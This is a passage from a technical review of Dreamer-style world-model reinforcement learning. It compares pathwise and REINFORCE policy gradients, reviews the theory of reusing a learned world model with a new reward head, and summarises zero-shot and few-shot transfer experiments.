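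This does not work for discrete actions, since a button is either pressed or not. For these actions, the first Dreamer used the straight-through estimator, which passes the gradient to the action probabilities. DreamerV2 later used the same estimator for its categorical latent states.

The straight-through gradient has low variance but can be systematically wrong. Suppose the policy presses a button with probability p, and the learned model predicts a return of x², where x is 1 for a press and 0 otherwise. The expected return is p, so the correct derivative is 1. The straight-through estimator differentiates x² at the sampled value, which gives 2 after a press and 0 otherwise, or 2p on average. This average is correct only at p = 0.5, and at p = 0.9 it is 1.8. Training examples contain only x = 0 or x = 1, so the data don't determine the slope of the network's prediction between those values.

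### What the first Dreamer achieved

Hafner and colleagues tested the first Dreamer on 20 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, using only images as input and the same settings for every task. After 5 million environment steps, Dreamer averaged 823 points out of a possible 1,000 or so, while PlaNet averaged 332. D4PG, a strong model-free agent, averaged 786 after 1 billion steps, or 200 times as much experience. Computing time was similar, at just under 25 hours for Dreamer and 24 for D4PG.

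D4PG's average covers only 18 tasks because it had no published scores on two tasks with a four-legged robot. Dreamer averaged 814 on those 18. D4PG scored higher on 12 of them, often by a small margin, but Dreamer made up for this on the others, for example by scoring 812 against 482 on swinging up a pole with rare rewards. I would summarise this as similar final performance with far less data, though "exceeds" is a fair description of the average alone.

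PlaNet also scores lower here than in its own paper. In that paper, Hafner and colleagues tuned how many times PlaNet repeats each action to suit the task, but here they fixed it at two.

To measure what the value head adds, "Dream to Control" compared three agents over a range of imagination horizons: the full Dreamer, PlaNet, and an agent with no value head that trained its policy head only on the sum of imagined rewards. Dreamer was much less sensitive to the horizon and did well even with short ones. At a horizon of 20 steps, it beat both alternatives on 16 of the 20 tasks and tied on the other 4.

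Agents without a value head did well on tasks such as walking, where good actions are rewarded at once. They did badly on tasks such as the acrobot, a two-link pendulum that the agent has to swing upright, where the reward comes much later. An imagined trajectory of 15 steps covers only 30 of an episode's 1,000 environment steps, and without a value head, rewards after that point don't affect the policy. On swinging up a simple pendulum, PlaNet, which has no value head, scored 3 and Dreamer scored 833.

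A value head doesn't always make up for a short horizon. Deng trained policies by differentiating through exact simulators, splitting each episode into segments and estimating the return beyond each segment in two ways. With short segments, performance collapsed when the estimate came from a learned value function, and declined more gradually when it came from rewards observed later in the episode. After a head swap, the value head is certainly wrong at first, so a short horizon may be riskier then than the first Dreamer's results suggest.

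### The alternative: score-function gradients

An agent can also train its policy without differentiating through the world model. The score-function gradient, usually called REINFORCE, needs only the sampled actions and their returns:

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \sum_t (R_t - v_t)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The policy update raises the probability of actions that led to higher returns than the value head predicted and lowers the probability of those that led to lower returns. Subtracting the value $v_t$, called a baseline, from the return makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its average.

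In a one-step version of the toy model with θ = 0, the policy samples its action from a normal distribution around θ with standard deviation 0.1. All three estimates below have the correct average, 2, but their individual samples vary by very different amounts.

| Estimate | Average | Standard deviation of one sample |
|---|---|---|
| Pathwise | 2 | 0.2 |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 2 | 2.8 |
| REINFORCE without baseline | 2 | 10.7 |

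Even with the baseline, REINFORCE needs about 200 times as many samples for the same precision. This is a serious drawback on a physical robot but a much smaller one in a world model that generates thousands of trajectories at once.

REINFORCE can handle abrupt changes that the pathwise gradient misses. Suppose the toy reward were 1 beyond position 1 and 0 everywhere else. The reward's slope is zero on both sides of the jump, so the pathwise gradient would be zero even though a larger θ makes the reward more likely. *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which pathwise gradients typically have lower variance but may be biased where the simulation is discontinuous, while REINFORCE is unbiased.

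The REINFORCE gradient is unbiased only for the return inside the world model. If the model is wrong about what happens when the robot steps backwards, REINFORCE still estimates the gradient of the imagined return, which differs from the real one. Dreamer's returns also include estimates from the value head, which add further bias.

REINFORCE suits a head swap because the new reward head only has to predict the right values on imagined states. A pathwise gradient also requires the right slopes, which a network trained on a modest set of relabelled examples may get wrong even when its values are right. REINFORCE also tolerates some noise in the values. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves that reward errors that average out to zero leave the gradient unbiased, and that the extra variance they cause shrinks as the agent imagines more trajectories. The proof doesn't cover a reward head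 that consistently overestimates reward in some region, which is the more worrying case when the new policy reaches states outside the old data.

### Which version of Dreamer uses which gradient

Many descriptions treat backpropagation through imagined dynamics as the defining feature of the whole Dreamer family. Deng, for example, writes that DreamerV3 trains its policy this way. That is true of the first Dreamer, but later versions rely partly or wholly on REINFORCE:

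| Version | Continuous actions | Discrete actions |
|---|---|---|
| First Dreamer (2019) | pathwise | pathwise, with straight-through |
| DreamerV2 (2020) | pathwise | REINFORCE |
| DreamerV3, first version (January 2023) | pathwise | REINFORCE |
| DreamerV3, revised version (2024) | REINFORCE | REINFORCE |

Deng was discussing continuous control, and for those tasks the description therefore fits the first version of the DreamerV3 paper but not the revised one.

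DreamerV2's policy loss weights the REINFORCE term by ρ and the pathwise term by 1 − ρ. Hafner and colleagues expected the pathwise gradient to learn faster at first and REINFORCE to reach a better final policy. In practice they used whichever worked substantially better in each domain, setting ρ to 1 for REINFORCE on Atari and to 0 for the pathwise gradient on continuous control. One of the continuous control tasks was making a simulated humanoid with 21 action dimensions walk from images alone.

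In its Atari ablations, "Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models" tested an agent that mixed REINFORCE and pathwise gradients. Without REINFORCE, the agent did worse on 44 of 55 games and better on 5, and its overall score fell from 0.25 to 0.15. The paper suggests that the bias of the straight-through estimator was to blame. This seems plausible, since on Atari the pathwise gradient has to pass through discrete actions as well as discrete latent states. Removing the pathwise gradient hurt much less, with worse results on 24 games and better results on 18. Mixing the two helped a lot on James Bond and Seaquest but made little difference overall, and the final Atari agent used REINFORCE alone.

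The first version of DreamerV3 kept this division. In the revised paper, Hafner and colleagues use REINFORCE for both kinds of action, but they don't explain why in their description of the method. A single gradient suits an agent meant to run with one configuration everywhere. Their ablations cover the robustness measures and the signals that train the world model, but not this choice, so it is hard to know how much it matters. Dreamer 4 also trains a policy inside its world model, but with a different objective.

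Some other methods still use pathwise gradients. *SuperMimic* (2026) and *DynaMimic* (2026) both train humanoid robots to copy recorded motions by backpropagating through 32 imagined steps of a fixed, learned world model. Their models predict the robot's physical state instead of a latent state learned from images, and DynaMimic's includes the equations of rigid-body motion, which probably makes the gradients more reliable.

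Combining the two gradients can also help with longer trajectories. Parmas, Seno and Aoki (2023), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Scalable Composite Policy Gradient Estimators*, found that Dreamer failed with long imagination horizons. Their combined method, which gives more weight to whichever gradient is less noisy, worked reliably at those horizons with little extra computation.

Backpropagating through a very large world model takes a lot of compute, so *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) proposes generating trajectories with a large model and computing the gradient through a small one.

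### Keeping rewards of different sizes comparable

DreamerV3's policy loss divides the REINFORCE term by a measure of how widely returns vary:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \left[\text{sg}\!\left(\frac{R_t - v_t}{\max(1, S)}\right) \ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t) + \eta\, \text{H}[\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)]\right]$$

H is the entropy of the policy, which is high when the policy spreads probability over many actions. Rewarding entropy keeps the agent exploring, and the weight η = 0.0003 controls how much. Without return normalisation, the right weight would depend on the task, because the same bonus could be negligible next to returns in the thousands but outweigh tiny ones.

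S is the difference between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the returns in a batch, smoothed over time. If S is 400, an action whose return is 40 higher than expected gets a scaled advantage of 0.1. Using percentiles instead of the smallest and largest returns keeps a few unusually easy episodes from inflating S and shrinking the other advantages.

The lower limit of 1 matters when rewards are rare. Before the agent has found any reward, its predicted returns are close to zero and differ mostly by noise. Dividing by their tiny spread would amplify that noise until it outweighed the entropy bonus, and the agent would stop exploring. With the limit, DreamerV3 scales down large returns but leaves small ones unchanged.

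This should make it easier to swap heads. S adjusts within a few hundred updates, so η doesn't need retuning even when the new reward has a completely different scale.

### Results of DreamerV2 and DreamerV3

DreamerV2 trained for just under 10 days on a single GPU for each Atari game. Its policy trained on 468 billion imagined states, about 10,000 times the number of inputs it received from the games. Its median score was 2.15 times that of a professional human player. Rainbow and IQN, two leading model-free agents, reached 1.47 and 1.29.

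The strength of this result depends on the measure. On the capped world-record score used in the ablations, DreamerV2 averaged 0.28 and IQN 0.21. Hafner and colleagues recommend this stricter measure because a median doesn't reflect how badly an agent does on its worst games.

DreamerV3 appeared in *Nature* in April 2025. Hafner and colleagues report that it outperformed specialised methods on more than 150 tasks with one configuration. The details in the revised paper show what that comparison consists of:

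| Domain | Tasks | Environment steps per task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | 57 | 200 million | better than MuZero, a planning agent with a learned model |
| Atari, small budget | 26 | 400,000 | better than all compared methods except EfficientZero |
| ProcGen (randomised game levels) | 16 | 50 million | equal to PPG, a tuned specialist |
| DMLab (3D mazes and puzzles) | 30 | 100 million | better than IMPALA and R2D2+ after 1 billion steps |
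| Robot control from images | 20 | 1 million | better than DrQ-v2 and CURL |
| Robot control from joint readings | 18 | 500,000 | better than D4PG, DMPO and MPO |

DreamerV3 also beat PPO, a widely used model-free method, in every domain. Hafner and colleagues tuned PPO to do well with one fixed configuration, so the comparison is reasonably fair. EfficientZero scored higher than DreamerV3 on the small Atari budget, but that result is harder to interpret because EfficientZero resets game levels early to get more varied data.

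The best-known result comes from Minecraft, where an agent has to complete 12 milestones in order, from collecting a log to mining a diamond. It gets a reward of 1 the first time it reaches each milestone in an episode, which ends when the player dies or after 30 minutes. All ten DreamerV3 agents found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, and each trained for about nine days on one GPU. The best of the other agents compared got as far as an iron pickaxe, the milestone before the diamond. An earlier system, VPT, had collected diamonds by learning from human players and then training on 720 GPUs for nine days.

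At the end of training, the agents still found diamonds in only 0.4% of episodes, while an experienced human needs about 20 minutes to find one. Following earlier work, Hafner and colleagues also made blocks break faster than in the normal game, because a policy that samples a new action at every step rarely holds a key down long enough to break them. In the January 2023 version, only 24 of 40 agents had found a diamond. The change of policy gradient can't explain the improvement since then, because Minecraft's actions are discrete and both versions used REINFORCE for them.

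Scientific American's *This AI Speedrunner Taught Itself to Play Minecraft* (2025) reported that Dreamer's creators regard this result as a step towards machines that apply knowledge from one domain in another. In the same article, the Harvard computer scientist Keyon Vafa described it more narrowly, as training one algorithm that does well on many different tasks.

Vafa's description is closer to what the experiments tested. Hafner and colleagues used the same settings for all 150 tasks but trained a separate agent, with its own world model, for each one. In the first version of the paper, they listed this as a limitation and suggested training larger models on several overlapping tasks, because they expected world models to transfer well.

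## Theory: when a new head on an old model should be enough

The argument for reusing a world model starts from how reinforcement learning defines a task. The standard formal description, a Markov decision process, lists the states, the actions, the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the reward r(s, a) and the discount γ. P gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and the reward doesn't appear in it. A policy π has the value

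$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_{P,\pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

P and π determine which states the agent visits, and r only scores them. An agent that knows P therefore has a complete description of any new task once it has the new r, and it can work out a good policy by computation alone.

The toy model of the previous section, an agent that takes two equal steps θ along a line, makes this concrete. Suppose the target moves from position 1 to position −1, so the reward becomes −(s′ + 1)². The return is now

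$$J(\theta) = -(\theta + 1)^2 - (2\theta + 1)^2$$

The derivative of the new task's score is −6 − 10θ. The gradient at θ = 0 changes from 6 to −6, and the best step changes from 0.6 to −0.6. The dynamics, s′ = s + a, haven't changed. The old policy would score −7.4 on the new task, and the retrained one scores −0.2.

Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, treat predicting consequences and comparing them as separate abilities, either of which can fail while the other works. Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, add that a reward often expresses what a user wants rather than a property of the environment. On that view, there is little reason to relearn the environment each time the user wants something else.

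### What the argument assumes

For a new head to be enough, the new task must have the same dynamics as the old one, and the latent state must retain whatever the new reward depends on. The training data must also cover the states that the new policy will visit, and the agent needs a source of rewards for the new task.

The simplest case where a new head isn't enough is when the dynamics change. Suppose the toy agent has to carry a load in the new task, which halves the length of every step. The old model still predicts s′ = s + a, so the agent picks θ = −0.6 and expects to visit −0.6 and −1.2. It actually reaches −0.3 and −0.6 and scores −0.65. Even a perfect reward head can't help, because it would score the wrong positions.

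Suppose a robot has learned to reach a door in a room with a lamp that is red in half of the episodes and green in the rest. The lamp's colour never affected the reward, so the latent state may have dropped it. If it did, and a new task pays 1 for pressing a button when the lamp is green and −1 when it is red, a new reward head receives the same input in both cases and can do no better than predict the average reward for pressing, 0. The robot then has no reason to press the button, although an agent that knew the colour would earn 0.5 per episode on average. Relabelling the stored data gives correct rewards, because the images show the colour, but the head can't fit them until further training of the encoder restores the colour to the latent state.

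The latent state must also include anything that affects the reward indirectly. If a wall switch changes the lamp's colour, the state must include the switch too. In one of Tamassia and colleagues' grid worlds, the reward depends only on the agent's position, but the agent must also know which way it is facing to choose between turning and moving forwards.

A reward's causal ancestors are the variables that affect it directly or through other variables. *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (Zhang, McAllister and colleagues, 2020) proves that a latent state which encodes all the causal ancestors of one reward also serves any new reward that depends on a subset of them. A state learned for walking should therefore work for running, which depends on forward speed and the same factors behind it, but not for picking up objects, because objects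 had no influence on the walking reward.

They tested the favourable half of this prediction by training an encoder on a simulated robot's walking task, freezing it, and successfully training new policies to stand and to run. But their agent learned its policies with a model-free algorithm, so they tested only the encoder, not whether a learned dynamics model can support imagined training on the new task.

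Poor data coverage can mislead an agent even when the dynamics are the same. Suppose that leftward steps on the toy agent's line have always been twice as long as intended. The old policy only ever stepped right, so its data don't show this, and the model predicts s′ = s + a everywhere. The agent therefore chooses θ = −0.6, when the best step is −0.3. It expects a return of −0.2, but it lands on −1.2 and then −2.4 and scores −2, the same as if it had stood still.

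*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) gets its rewards by relabelling stored experience. This requires a reward function that can be evaluated on the stored data. A formula in terms of joint angles is no use if the agent kept only images, and if the reward is a person's approval, someone has to go through the recordings.

Even with a usable formula for the new reward, the head may learn nothing useful. Suppose the new reward is 1 within 0.1 of position −1 and 0 elsewhere. If the stored positions all lie to the right of 0, every relabelled reward is 0, and a head trained on those rewards predicts 0 everywhere.

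Tamassia and colleagues avoid fitting a new head by making part of the latent state readable. Their model predicts a few named properties, such as the agent's coordinates, and computes the reward from these with an explicit formula. If the model gives a probability of 0.9 that the agent is in the goal's column and 0.8 that it is in the goal's row, the predicted reward is their product, 0.72. Moving the goal only means changing two coordinates in the formula. However, the user has to name the relevant properties in advance, and the model has to predict them correctly. A task that depends on any other property still needs a new head.

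### The simulation lemma

So far the model has been either right or wrong. Learned models are approximately right, and the simulation lemma bounds how much an approximate model can distort the value of a policy. Kearns and Singh introduced it in 2002 to study exploration. For a fixed policy and rewards between 0 and R_max, it is

$$|\hat V^\pi(s) - V^\pi(s)| \le \frac{e_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\, e_P\, R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

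where V̂ is the value inside the model. The reward error e_R is the largest mistake in the predicted reward for any state and action. The transition error e_P is the largest total variation distance between the predicted and the true distribution over next states. This distance is the share of probability that one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If a door opens to the left 50% of the time and the model predicts 51%, the distance is 0.01.

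The proof adds up what can go wrong at each step:

1. The predicted reward is off by at most e_R.
2. The model sends at most a share e_P of the probability to the wrong next states. No state is worth less than 0 or more than R_max/(1 − γ), so this costs at most γ e_P R_max/(1 − γ).
3. The same two errors can occur again at the next step, discounted by γ, and so on. The sum 1 + γ + γ² + … equals 1/(1 − γ), which multiplies both costs.

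With γ = 0.99, R_max = 1 and e_P = 0.001, the second term, which comes from transition error, is 9.9, while the highest possible value is 100. A reward error of the same size contributes only 0.1. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also concludes that transition errors matter much more than reward errors, because the value error they cause grows with the square of the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ). For a head swap, this suggests that small errors in the new reward head matter less than small errors in the old dynamics.

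The constants vary between papers because many measure transition error by the L1 distance, which is twice the total variation distance. The version in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) has an extra 2 in the denominator for this reason.

The lemma is relevant to reuse because e_P doesn't depend on the reward. A model with a small e_P has the same guarantee for every reward in the same range, including rewards devised after it was trained. Only e_R has to be established again for each task.

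The lemma compares one policy in two environments, whereas a Dreamer agent chooses its policy inside the model. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that choosing the policy this way at most doubles the possible loss, because the model may undervalue the truly best policy by the full bound and overvalue the chosen one by as much. In the example above, the policy that is best inside the model could therefore be up to 19.8 worse in the real environment than the best policy there.

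They also found that the standard bound is too pessimistic when errors are large. Its proof allows the model to misplace a fresh share of probability at every step until it has misplaced more than 100% of it. Their own bound counts only the probability that is still in the right place. With rewards between 0 and 1, it is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-e_R}{1-\gamma(1-e_P)}$$

For γ = 0.99 and a perfect reward head, the two compare as follows:

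| Transition error e_P | Standard bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.02 | 198 | 66.4 |

Lobel and Parr constructed a case that reaches this bound, so no bound that uses only these quantities can be smaller. In their case, the agent stays in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step, but the model wrongly assigns a small probability to moving to a zero-reward state that the agent can never leave. This error has the same effect as discounting future rewards more heavily.

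A longer horizon makes the requirement stricter. At DreamerV3's γ of 0.997, the highest possible value is 333, and a transition error of 0.001 can distort the value by 83, or 25% of that maximum. At γ = 0.99, the same error can distort it by 9% of the maximum.

### What the bound leaves open for learned networks

Because e_P is a maximum over all states and actions, an error in a single state can make the bound very loose. If a network is perfect everywhere except in one state, which it gets completely wrong, then e_P = 1 and the standard bound is 9,900 on a scale of 100, even if no sensible policy ever visits that state. We also can't measure e_P for a robot that sees the world through a camera.

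It is more realistic to average the error over the states that the policy visits, either in the learned model, as in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023), or in the true environment, as in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026). But those must be the states that the new policy visits, while the training loss is averaged over the old data. Suppose a model has an error of 0.5 whenever the robot steps backwards and is otherwise perfect, and 0.1% of the stored steps go backwards. Its average error is 0.0005 on the stored data but 0.5 for a policy that always walks backwards.

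The survey gives a version of the lemma that separates these effects. One term measures the model's error on its training data, and the other measures how far the evaluated policy departs from the policy that collected that data. Swapping the reward reliably makes the second term large.

Total variation distance can also be large when a predicted continuous movement is nearly right. If a robot's hand will certainly end up at 10.0 cm and the model is certain of 10.1 cm, the two distributions don't overlap and the distance is 1, its maximum. For most rewards such a miss is harmless, so the lemma can greatly overstate the effect of small spatial errors.

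Dreamer's training loss can't be used to measure e_P either. DreamerV3 stops improving its forecast once the KL divergence from the encoding falls below 1 nat. At that threshold, Pinsker's inequality guarantees only that the total variation distance is below 0.71. To guarantee 0.001, the divergence would have to fall to 0.000002 nats. Part of the divergence also isn't error, because even a perfect forecast diverges from the encoding when the outcome is random, such as which way a door will open.

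So the lemma supports the reasoning behind reusing a world model and implies that dynamics errors are the main risk, but only experiments can show whether a particular Dreamer model will work for a new task.

### The opposing view: a model need only be right about values

The lemma requires a model that predicts every next state correctly. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this usually wastes a network's limited capacity, because planning uses predicted states only to look up their values.

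Their definition relies on the Bellman operator, which takes a function v that assigns a number to each state and computes an updated estimate one step earlier:

$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi,\, s' \sim P}\left[r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\right]$$

Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same Bellman update for every policy and function in those sets.

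Suppose an action in state A always leads to state C, but a model predicts that it leads to B. If B and C are both worth 5, γ = 0.9 and there is no immediate reward, the model's value for A is 4.5, which is correct despite the wrong prediction. If a new reward makes B worth 10 and C worth 0, the model's value for A becomes 9, but the true value is 0. A new reward head that scores B and C perfectly doesn't fix this, because the model still predicts the wrong state.

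Value equivalence connects to the simulation lemma in the second step of the proof, where misplaced probability matters only through the values of the states that receive it. The total variation distance accounts for every possible assignment of values to states, while value equivalence requires zero error only for the chosen assignments. In the example, the distance is 1, the maximum, but the model makes no error on its own task.

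In small environments, Grimm and colleagues tested models too simple to represent the dynamics exactly. Models trained for value equivalence led to better policies than models trained to predict transitions, and the gap was widest when the models were most restricted. This is evidence that an agent with a small network and a single task may do better with a specialised model.

They also show that a model has less room to specialise as it has to serve more functions. With 10 states and 4 actions, a transition table has 400 entries. Each function that isn't a linear combination of the earlier ones adds up to 40 constraints on those entries. With ten such functions and policies that cover all the actions, only the exact model satisfies every constraint. A model that has to serve enough different values therefore ends up describing the whole environment, which is a reason to train on many tasks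 if one wants to reuse the model.

The tasks need to differ in which features of the state affect their values. In *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), Grimm, Barreto and colleagues prove that if some feature of the state never affects the values, a model may give that feature arbitrary dynamics and still lead to an optimal policy. In the room with the lamp, adding a second reward that depends on the colour would help, but training on more ways of reaching the door wouldn't if none of them depends on the colour.

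MuZero is the best-known agent of this kind. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, trained its model to predict only the reward, the value and the policy over the next five steps. The hidden state doesn't have to reconstruct the observation or correspond to the true state. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that the transition model has no training target of its own. MuZero still matched AlphaZero, an earlier program that was given the rules, at Go, chess and shogi. So a model can work very well for one task even if nothing in its training requires it to represent what another reward would need.

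He, Moerland and colleagues tested how far such models generalise even when the reward stays the same in *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023). They trained MuZero on two simple control problems, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and on the Atari game Breakout, then compared the model's predicted returns with the true ones. The errors grew with the number of steps predicted, and they were larger for action sequences that the agent was unlikely to choose. In the two control problems, models from early in training badly misjudged the better policies that the agent learned later.

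He and colleagues then had the agent search with the model but without its learned policy, which normally suggests promising moves. In Lunar Lander and Breakout the search failed completely. A new reward requires this kind of search, because the old policy suggests moves that serve the old goal. The researchers caution that their results may not apply to agents trained with other losses, and they expect that a model trained with a reconstruction loss might generalise better when data are scarce.

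The old task also persists in MuZero's value targets. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) describes a case where the reward changes in one region and the agent collects new experience only there. The targets computed from stored trajectories in other regions stay the same, so the old values remain. An agent avoids this problem if it relabels its data and retrains its value head in imagination, as Sekar and colleagues' agent does.

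### Where Dreamer falls between the two

Tamassia and colleagues describe the latent states of MuZero and TD-MPC as "fully" dependent on the training reward and Dreamer's as "partially" dependent, since Dreamer's image loss shapes them too. For the lamp, the different ways of training lead to different expectations:

| Training signal | What the latent state has to keep | Lamp colour after the door task |
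|---|---|---|
| Reward, value and policy (MuZero) | whatever predicts these three | free to disappear |
| Bisimulation (Zhang and colleagues) | causal ancestors of the old reward | should disappear |
| Image, reward and continuation (Dreamer) | whatever reduces the image error, plus what predicts the reward | should remain if the lamp is large enough in the image |

Bisimulation training places two observations close together in the latent space when they lead to the same rewards now and in the future. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) concludes from maze experiments that such representations suit a known reward but are less suitable when the later task is unknown or may change.

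Keeping everything visible in the latent state can hurt control when the background is distracting. Zhang and colleagues tested this by changing the backgrounds of simulated control tasks. With plain backgrounds, an agent trained by reconstruction generally did best. With natural videos playing behind the robot, their bisimulation agent did much better than the reconstruction-based ones. When a reconstruction-based model is reused, the details a new task needs must therefore share the limited space in the latent state with the video.

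Theory therefore predicts that a Dreamer model should adapt to a new reward more easily than a MuZero model, particularly in clean simulated scenes where almost everything visible belongs to the robot or its task. The earlier ablations are consistent with this, since DreamerV2 performed almost as well when the reward no longer shaped its latent state.

Reconstruction does not improve coverage, however, because the data still come from the old policy. Sekar and colleagues address this by collecting data without a task, using a policy that seeks out states where the model's predictions are uncertain.

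## Experiments that change only the reward, with little or no new data

The most direct way to test a head swap is to change only the reward and keep the robot, its physics and the camera the same. This guarantees unchanged dynamics, which is one of the theory's conditions for reuse. Success then shows that a model can serve a new goal in a familiar environment, but not whether it would work for a robot with longer legs or on a slippery floor.

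The other conditions can still fail. How the agent collected its data matters most, so the experiments below start with agents that explored without any task.

### Exploring without a task

Plan2Explore, an agent by Sekar and colleagues, uses the first Dreamer's world model and trains its policy in imagination, but during exploration it receives a bonus for uncertainty instead of a task reward.

The bonus is the variance among the predictions of five small networks that train alongside the world model. Each network receives the recurrent state and an action, and predicts the encoder's output for the next image, a vector of 1,024 numbers. The networks start from different random weights, so their predictions differ in situations with little data and converge as data accumulate.

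If the networks predict 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 for one of the 1,024 numbers, the variance is 0.025. After many visits to the same situation, all five predict about 1.0 and the bonus falls to nearly zero, which gives the agent a reason to go elsewhere.

Variance has an advantage over prediction error, another common bonus. If the next value is 0 or 1 with equal probability, networks that minimise squared error will all settle on 0.5. Their disagreement disappears, but each prediction is still wrong by 0.5, so an agent rewarded for prediction error would keep returning to observe the random value.

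The bonus depends only on the recurrent state and the action, so the agent can compute it for imagined states and plan toward places it has never visited. Sekar and colleagues compared this agent with a version that could look only one step beyond its stored experience. After brief practice on each of eight tasks, the full agent averaged 644 points and the one-step version averaged 259.

### Fitting new heads to old data

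After exploration, the agent has a world model and a store of experience with no task rewards. It then receives a reward function, uses it to relabel the stored data, fits a new reward head and trains new policy and value heads in imagination. In the zero-shot test, it runs the policy in the environment only to measure the score. In the few-shot test, it also adds the new episode to its store and repeats the process.

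The relabelling depends on more than the agent's own observations. One of Sekar and colleagues' tasks is to make the "cheetah", a simulated running robot, run backwards. The reward is the backward speed divided by 10 metres per second, capped at 1, so a speed of 4 metres per second earns 0.4. A single image doesn't show speed, so relabelling the data requires the simulator's record of the robot's physical state, or the rewards themselves.

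Later studies often calculate the rewards during exploration, as Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues did in one test in *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022). They trained a reward head on the exploration data but stopped its gradient so that it could not affect the world model or the exploration. The result is the same as relabelling, except that the researchers must know the task in advance.

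Even in the zero-shot test, this gives the agent a lot of information about the task. After 3.5 million environment steps, with each action applied for two steps, Plan2Explore's replay buffer can supply up to 1.75 million examples labeled with rewards.

### Zero-shot and few-shot scores

Sekar and colleagues tested Plan2Explore on 20 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with only images as input and three random seeds per task. They mainly compared it with a Dreamer agent that received the task reward throughout its 3.5 million steps. They also tested an agent that explored with random actions instead, and adapted it to each task in the same way.

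| Zero-shot score | Plan2Explore | Random actions | Dreamer with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 20 tasks | 564 | 342 | 695 |
| Cheetah: run | 784 | 1 | 889 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot): hop | 433 | 12 | 337 |
| Pole on a cart: balance | 951 | 963 | 970 |
| Four-legged robot: walk | 183 | 130 | 921 |
| Two-joint arm: reach, hard version | 67 | 4 | 438 |

On average, Plan2Explore reached 81% of Dreamer's score with no practice on the task. It scored higher than Dreamer on two tasks, spinning an object with a finger and hopping, and less than half as high on the last two tasks in the table.

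Random exploration yields about half of Dreamer's average score. It is enough for balancing a pole, where the agent starts near the states it needs, but nearly useless for running, because random actions never make the cheetah run. Exploration matters most for tasks like running, and the cheetah result is the most impressive in the table.

Sekar and colleagues conclude that Plan2Explore "almost matches" Dreamer. That is fair for the eight tasks they highlight, where it averaged 637 against Dreamer's 702, but the gap is larger on the other twelve, where it averaged 515 against 690.

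The few-shot test used those eight tasks. Plan2Explore explored for a million steps and then trained on the task for 150,000, while Dreamer trained on the task for all 1.15 million. Plan2Explore averaged 644, Dreamer averaged 700, and an agent that explored with random actions averaged 155.

With only three seeds, individual scores are noisy, so the averages are more reliable than any single row. On the easy version of the reaching task, for example, Dreamer scored 919 after 1.15 million steps in the few-shot test but 544 after 3.5 million in the zero-shot test.

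### Reusing a model that learned one task

Most people who want to swap heads will have an agent that has already learned some task, not one trained only to explore. Sekar and colleagues tested this case by training a Dreamer agent to make the cheetah run forwards, then giving its world model three new rewards, for running backwards, flipping forwards and flipping backwards. The model did well on running forwards but about as badly as random exploration on the other three tasks. Plan2Explore's model, trained through exploration, did well on all four.

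The forward-running reward had shaped the latent state, and the stored experience contained little except forward running. The experiment doesn't separate these two possible causes, but the narrow data are the likelier one, because the reward's influence on the latent state mattered little to DreamerV2's performance on Atari.

Tamassia and colleagues ran a harsher version of this test in August 2026, with DreamerV3 and rewards that are zero except at the goal. They used five small environments:

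- **MiniGrid, small and large:** a grid of four rooms, which the agent sees from above. The rooms measure 3 × 3 cells in the small version and 5 × 5 in the large one.
- **MiniWorld, small and large:** four rooms in 3D, which the agent sees from its own position, with finer movements in the large version.
- **Sokoban:** a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets.

In the four-room environments, the agent first learned to reach the centre of the top-right room, and the goal then changed to the centre of the bottom-left room. In Sokoban, the new task was to push all three boxes to targets on the opposite side.

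One study adapted DreamerV3 in two ways, both using relabelled experience and no new interaction with the environment. The first method kept the latent dynamics frozen and trained new reward, continue, policy and value heads, and it failed in all five environments. The second unfroze the whole world model and succeeded only in the small MiniGrid environment.

Their own model computes its reward from named properties, as described earlier: the agent's coordinates in the rooms and the boxes' coordinates in Sokoban. Once the formula has the new goal, only the policy and value heads need training, again in imagination. They tried three levels of supervision for these properties:

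| Supervision during the first task | Adaptation to the new task |
|---|---|
| True coordinates at every step | fast in all five environments |
| True coordinates only at possible goals | worked in four, struggled in the large MiniWorld |
| None, with new reward and continue heads fitted to relabelled data | worked in four of the five |
| DreamerV3, new heads on a frozen model | failed in all five |
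| DreamerV3, whole model unfrozen | worked only in the small MiniGrid |

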